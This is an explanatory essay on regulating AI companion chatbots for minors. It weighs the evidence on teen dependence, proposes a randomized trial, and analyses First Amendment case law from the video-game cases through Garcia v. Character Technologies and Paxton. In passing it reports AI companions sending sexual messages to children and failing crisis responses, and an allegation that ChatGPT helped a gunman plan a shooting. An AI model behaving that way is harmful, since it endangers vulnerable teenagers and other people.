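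In the MIT and OpenAI trial, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week, and problematic use was also close to the minimum. According to the 2026 review of human-like chatbots, some groups of users show dependence-like behavior, but nobody has yet measured how much harm chatbots cause in the population as a whole. Sceptics can add that psychologists once warned about violent games with similar confidence, partly because of studies that later looked weak. A rating board that repeated that mistake would scare parents away from something that comforts some lonely teenagers.

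The main reply is that waiting is also risky. Good trials take years, and companies replace their models faster than that. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. If regulators had to wait for a trial of each new model, they would never act. Some measures also need less evidence than others. Sending a suicidal teenager to a crisis line has little downside even if chatbots turn out to be harmless, and there is no good reason for a companion to make sexual advances to a child. A complete ban takes more away from teenagers, so its supporters should have to provide stronger evidence.

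Testers have already documented sexual messages and failed crisis responses from AI companions. The sceptics are right that nobody has so far shown companions to be addictive for most teenagers, or to make them lonelier on average, but this weakens only the arguments that depend on long-term attachment.

### The study that would help most

Nagata and colleagues call for long-term studies of teenagers that use objective data as well as questionnaires. A rating board would learn even more from a randomized trial of a companion's features. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use companions, so nobody would need to start using one for the trial. Half would get a version with memory, affection and unprompted messages, and the other half would get a plainer version with the same crisis safeguards.

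The trial would have to last at least six months, since attachment takes time to develop. The company would supply usage records, and teenagers and parents would report separately on loneliness, sleep and time with friends. The researchers should fix their analysis in advance, as Przybylski and Weinstein did, and plan a separate analysis of teenagers who were lonely or anxious at the start.

Such a trial would need to be large. As a rule of thumb, it needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. That means 400 people in each group for a difference of 0.2, and 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. Measuring the effect on lonely teenagers alone would require the same number of lonely teenagers in each group.

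If the plainer version left teenagers less lonely or led them to spend more time with friends, a board would have a solid reason to age-restrict the affectionate features. If a large trial found no difference, even among vulnerable teenagers, the case for restricting those features would be much weaker, and the board could focus on sexual content and crisis responses.

New York's law will make such a trial illegal there from January 1, 2027, because companies may not give minors the affectionate version after that date. But researchers could compare teenagers in New York with those in neighboring states before and after the law takes effect. This would be less reliable than a randomized trial, since some teenagers will get around the rules and the states differ in other ways. Researchers would need to survey the teenagers before the end of 2026 to have a baseline.

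## What the First Amendment allows beyond ratings

A court could end New York's experiment before researchers learn anything from it. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and federal judges repeatedly relied on it to block laws against selling violent games to minors. Courts have not settled whether AI companions have the same protection.

### Why no law on game sales survived

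Lieberman had proposed labels instead of a ban because of the First Amendment. Four states and two cities went further, restricting minors' access to violent games between 2001 and the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *What's in a Game?* (2006). The game industry had challenged all six laws in federal court and won each time. Its lawyer, Paul Smith, told the senators that a pending federal bill, co-sponsored by Lieberman, to penalize sales of M-rated games to anyone under 17 would fail too.

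California's 2005 law went furthest in the courts. It imposed a fine of up to $1,000 for selling or renting a violent game to anyone under 18. It covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the game also met a test modeled on obscenity law. The test required, among other things, that the game lack serious artistic or other value for minors. Eleven states supported California in a joint brief. Richard Blumenthal, who later helped write the GUARD Act, signed it as Connecticut's attorney general.

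In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted against the law. Writing for five of them, Justice Antonin Scalia held that video games are protected speech because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world.

California argued that it could still keep the most violent games from children. States have long been able to stop shops from selling minors sexual material that is obscene by the standards for their age. But Scalia found no similar American tradition for violence, and noted that doves peck out the eyes of Cinderella's stepsisters in the Grimms' version. A legislature could not create a new category of unprotected speech just by deciding that its harm outweighed its value. It also didn't matter that players take part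 in the violence, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since 1969.

The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in free speech law. California had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. Its studies mostly showed correlation, and the state admitted that it could not prove a direct causal link. Because the state had the burden of proof, ambiguous evidence counted against it. Even if the studies were right, their lead researcher had testified that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects, and California did not restrict cartoons. The law also let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child the game, which Scalia thought was inconsistent with treating it as a serious danger.

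### How the ESRB helped defeat the law

California also defended the law as a help to parents. The majority answered that the ESRB's ratings already gave parents most of that help, citing a 2009 FTC finding that game shops restricted sales to children better than film and music sellers did. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that a fifth of underage shoppers could still buy M-rated games. The majority replied that about 18 percent of retailers sold alcohol to minors despite the legal ban, and that closing the "remaining modest gap" was not a compelling reason to restrict speech.

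Lawyers often describe voluntary ratings as a less restrictive alternative to a law. The appeals court in the same case used almost those words, and the Entertainment Software Association (2024) quotes its list of alternatives: the ESRB's ratings, educational campaigns and parental controls. The Supreme Court framed the issue slightly differently, asking whether parents still had a substantial need that the ratings did not meet. The answer depended on how well the ratings worked.

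In 2000, 85 percent of the FTC's teenage shoppers were able to buy M-rated games, a gap too large to call modest. California would probably have lost even then, because the majority thought the law's failure to cover cartoons and other media was enough by itself to invalidate it. Still, the industry's improved enforcement of its ratings gave it a useful defense.

AI companies could gain the same defense by founding a rating board that worked. The board would need outside tests like the FTC's to convince a court that it did. For now, a state could point to much larger gaps, such as Character.AI's old 12+ rating or the parent alerts that ChatGPT for Teens failed to send.

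Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against California's law only because he found its terms too vague. He criticized the majority for assuming that a new technology was fundamentally like an older one, and thought legislators might be better placed than judges to assess the new one. States defending laws on AI companions are likely to quote him.

### Why Minnesota could not enforce the ESRB's ratings

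Minnesota tried to avoid vague definitions by using the industry's own ratings. Its 2006 law set a $25 fine for anyone under 17 who knowingly bought or rented a game rated M or Adults Only. Jeff Johnson, the bill's sponsor in the state House, told the Senate hearing that a shopkeeper could see from the box whether the law applied. But he also predicted that a court might say "you can't use private industry to create the law", according to Engadget's *Minnesota's game law ruled unconstitutional* (2006).

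Judge James Rosenbaum of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota did say so, the day before the law was due to take effect. He explained in *Entertainment Software Association v. Hatch* (2006) that the ESRB was a private body with no duty to answer to the public. A publisher could contest a rating, but neither the public nor the state could, however harsh or lenient it was. Minnesota had also failed to show that the raters followed objective standards or that different panels would reach the same result. Rosenbaum relied partly on a 1970 decision against a city that had given film ratings legal force.

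The trade association that founded the ESRB brought this case, so the industry was fighting to keep its own ratings out of the law. The film studios supported the association, and the Motion Picture Association's brief in *Hatch v. ESA* (2006) also argued that Minnesota had improperly delegated legislative power.

The appeals court upheld the result without deciding whether a state may adopt private ratings. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Swanson*, Wollman (2008) ruled only that the state's proof of harm was too weak. He did so reluctantly, writing that demanding such strong proof "may reflect a refined estrangement from reality". The objection to private ratings therefore rests on trial judges' decisions, which other courts need not follow.

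Rosenbaum's reasoning is still persuasive. If Minnesota's law had survived, the ESRB could have changed what was illegal in the state by revising its criteria, without a legislative vote. A state using a rating board for AI companions could reduce this problem by writing the criteria itself, having a public official review the ratings, and letting both parents and companies appeal. California already writes the standards for its auditors. But these measures would address only the delegation problem. If a companion's replies are protected speech, writing the criteria would not give the state more freedom to restrict them.

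### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' words are speech protected by the First Amendment, and asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit for that reason. Judge Anne Conway's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) accepted part of the argument. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its users may have a right to receive what it writes, and the company could defend that right in court. Conway compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an age limit on behalf of young male customers.

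The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that it had not explained how its characters were like either, or why words that a language model strings together are speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

The order left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and she could have reconsidered the question later with more evidence. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let most of the case go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). FIRE, a free speech group, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character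 Technologies, Inc*, and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The settlement in January 2026 ended any chance of an appeal, and her order does not bind other judges.

The best argument for protecting chatbot output is based on the user's interest in receiving ideas. A teenager who asks a chatbot about religion, contraception or a war has that interest whether a person or a program composed the answer. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what chatbots may say. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a concern that, without protection, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes Conway's ruling.

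Garcia's lawyers argued that words are speech only if they reflect a human being's intent to communicate. They cited an old case in which a court declined to give free speech rights to Blackie, a talking cat, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company called the comparison misplaced, and the case is indeed a poor guide to users' rights. The point about intent is more serious, because nobody at Character Technologies wrote the messages that Sewell Setzer received, or read them before he did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in a 2024 case about social media, asking whether a platform that left its moderation to an AI tool was still making its own expressive choice.

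The users' argument seems stronger for ordinary questions and answers, since censoring a chatbot would deprive people of ideas just as censoring a library would. But the First Amendment doesn't shield protected speech from every law. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's free speech defense and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself when she was a teenager. A court could likewise treat a companion's messages as speech and still hold its operator responsible for some of them.

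### What the Supreme Court decided about age checks

Five weeks after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a Texas law that requires a website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for six justices that minors have no right to such material and that states may use ordinary means, including proof of age, to keep it from them. Adults do have a right to it, but the majority considered an age check only an incidental burden on that right.

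The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass than the test in *Brown*. The law had to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that strict scrutiny should apply, since Texas had burdened adults' access to speech because of its content.

More than 20 states had similar laws by September 2025, according to Tech Policy Press. Most use a threshold like Texas's, which makes no sense for a chatbot because a chatbot has no fixed stock of content to measure.

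States could drop the threshold and require an age check before sexual role-play, and *Paxton* would give them strong support. It gives much less support to the GUARD Act, which would bar minors even from companions that never mention sex. The Texas law survived because the state was already entitled to keep minors away from the material it covered. No court has established that a state may also keep them from nonsexual messages, such as a chatbot telling a 15-year-old that it enjoys his company.

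### Why companion laws regulate features

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to rules about content, such as a ban on certain lyrics, and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, such as a limit on how loud a concert may be. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Brown* that under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, legislators may act on a reasonable prediction from conflicting studies. The uncertain evidence about AI companions might therefore be enough to justify a time limit but not a ban on affectionate messages.

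This gives drafters a good reason to write rules about memory, notifications and time instead of forbidden topics. The table is a rough forecast of how courts would treat several rules for minors if they decided chatbot output is speech.

| Rule | Does it depend on what the chatbot writes? | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit and no push notifications (California) | No | Intermediate scrutiny |
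| No use of personal information from earlier sessions (New York) | Partly | Uncertain |
| No sexually explicit material (New York) | Yes | Easier to defend where the material is obscene for minors |
| No flattery, opinions or claims to have feelings (New York) | Yes | Strict scrutiny |
| No companions at all (GUARD Act) | Yes, because its definition includes displays of affection | Probably strict scrutiny |

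The title of New York's measure describes everything on its list as a feature, but a judge need not accept that label, because an official would have to read what a chatbot wrote to tell whether it had flattered a child. The state's best reply is that some of these statements mislead customers about a product. Companies have no right to deceive buyers, so a ban on chatbots claiming to be human outside role-play would probably survive. The argument is weaker when a pupil questions a simulated Abraham Lincoln and knows it is a chatbot.

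Parental consent raises a separate difficulty. In a footnote in *Brown*, the majority accepted that a state might make concert promoters turn away children whose parents had told the promoters not to admit them. But it rejected laws that keep children from hearing speech until a parent agrees, because these "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". By that reasoning, a parent's power under Adam's Law to shut off a companion is fairly safe from challenge, but the CHATBOT Act's requirement of consent before a teenager can open an account is vulnerable. The Act's sponsors could defend the requirement as a privacy rule, since an account lets a company collect a child's data, but the bill's limits on use go well beyond data.

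The footnote may carry less weight now. Of the five justices who joined it, Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg have died and Anthony Kennedy has retired, so at most two could hear a new case. Thomas, who later wrote the majority opinion in *Paxton*, dissented in *Brown* because he believed minors have no right to hear speech without going through their parents.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Adam's Law and New York's S9051B take effect in January 2027, and apparently no court had ruled on either by early December 2026. AI companies or their trade groups could sue before the states can enforce these laws, as the game industry did with California's law.

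In October 2026, the technology trade group NetChoice challenged California's Assembly Bill 56, which requires social media platforms to display mental health warnings (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*). NetChoice argues that the state cannot force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. It has also sued over New York's version, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado.

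These cases bear on any proposal for the government to require age ratings. States can generally make businesses disclose plain facts, such as "You are talking to an AI," and Rosenbaum saw nothing wrong in principle with making a shop post a sign about a valid law. An operator would have a stronger objection to being forced to print "Unsuitable for anyone under 16," because that is a judgment on which experts disagree. A company that joins a rating board has no such objection, because it has agreed to carry the label.

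The challenge to Texas's app store law, which had reached the Supreme Court by June 2026, bears more directly on age checks. The law covers all apps, including many without sexual content, so a decision on the merits could show how far states may extend *Paxton*.

Two other lawsuits test what courts can do without a new law. Florida's attorney general has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would restrict far more than companionship, and OpenAI could raise the same constitutional objections to it as to a statute. In the other case, a woman whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defense in federal court, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI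 In Shooting Suit*. That case might produce the next ruling on whether chatbot output is speech, but it concerns alleged help with planning a shooting, which is very different from a companion's affection.

### The ruling that would decide the most

If an appeals court, and eventually the Supreme Court, ruled on New York's law, the decision would settle more than a verdict in any family's lawsuit would. Most of the law's rules concern the imitation of a relationship, so the judges could hardly avoid the two main questions: whether a companion's replies are protected speech, and whether rules against simulated affection restrict the content of those replies.

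If the answer to both is yes, New York will need far better evidence than anyone has now, because the Supreme Court rejected a larger body of research on games in *Brown*. States could still restrict sexual material, punish deception and perhaps limit hours of use. A voluntary rating might be the only way left to address affection itself, as it has been for violence in games since 2011.

If the judges instead treat these features as part of a product's design, states can regulate them much as they regulate other products. Companies could still set up a rating board, but legislators could override any of its standards they considered too weak.

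New York could try again even if it lost. Kevin Saunders, a law professor who had helped draft several of the game laws, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2006 that a court's view of the science applies only to the evidence available at the time. States never found the evidence they needed against violent games, but research on AI companions and teenagers has barely begun.
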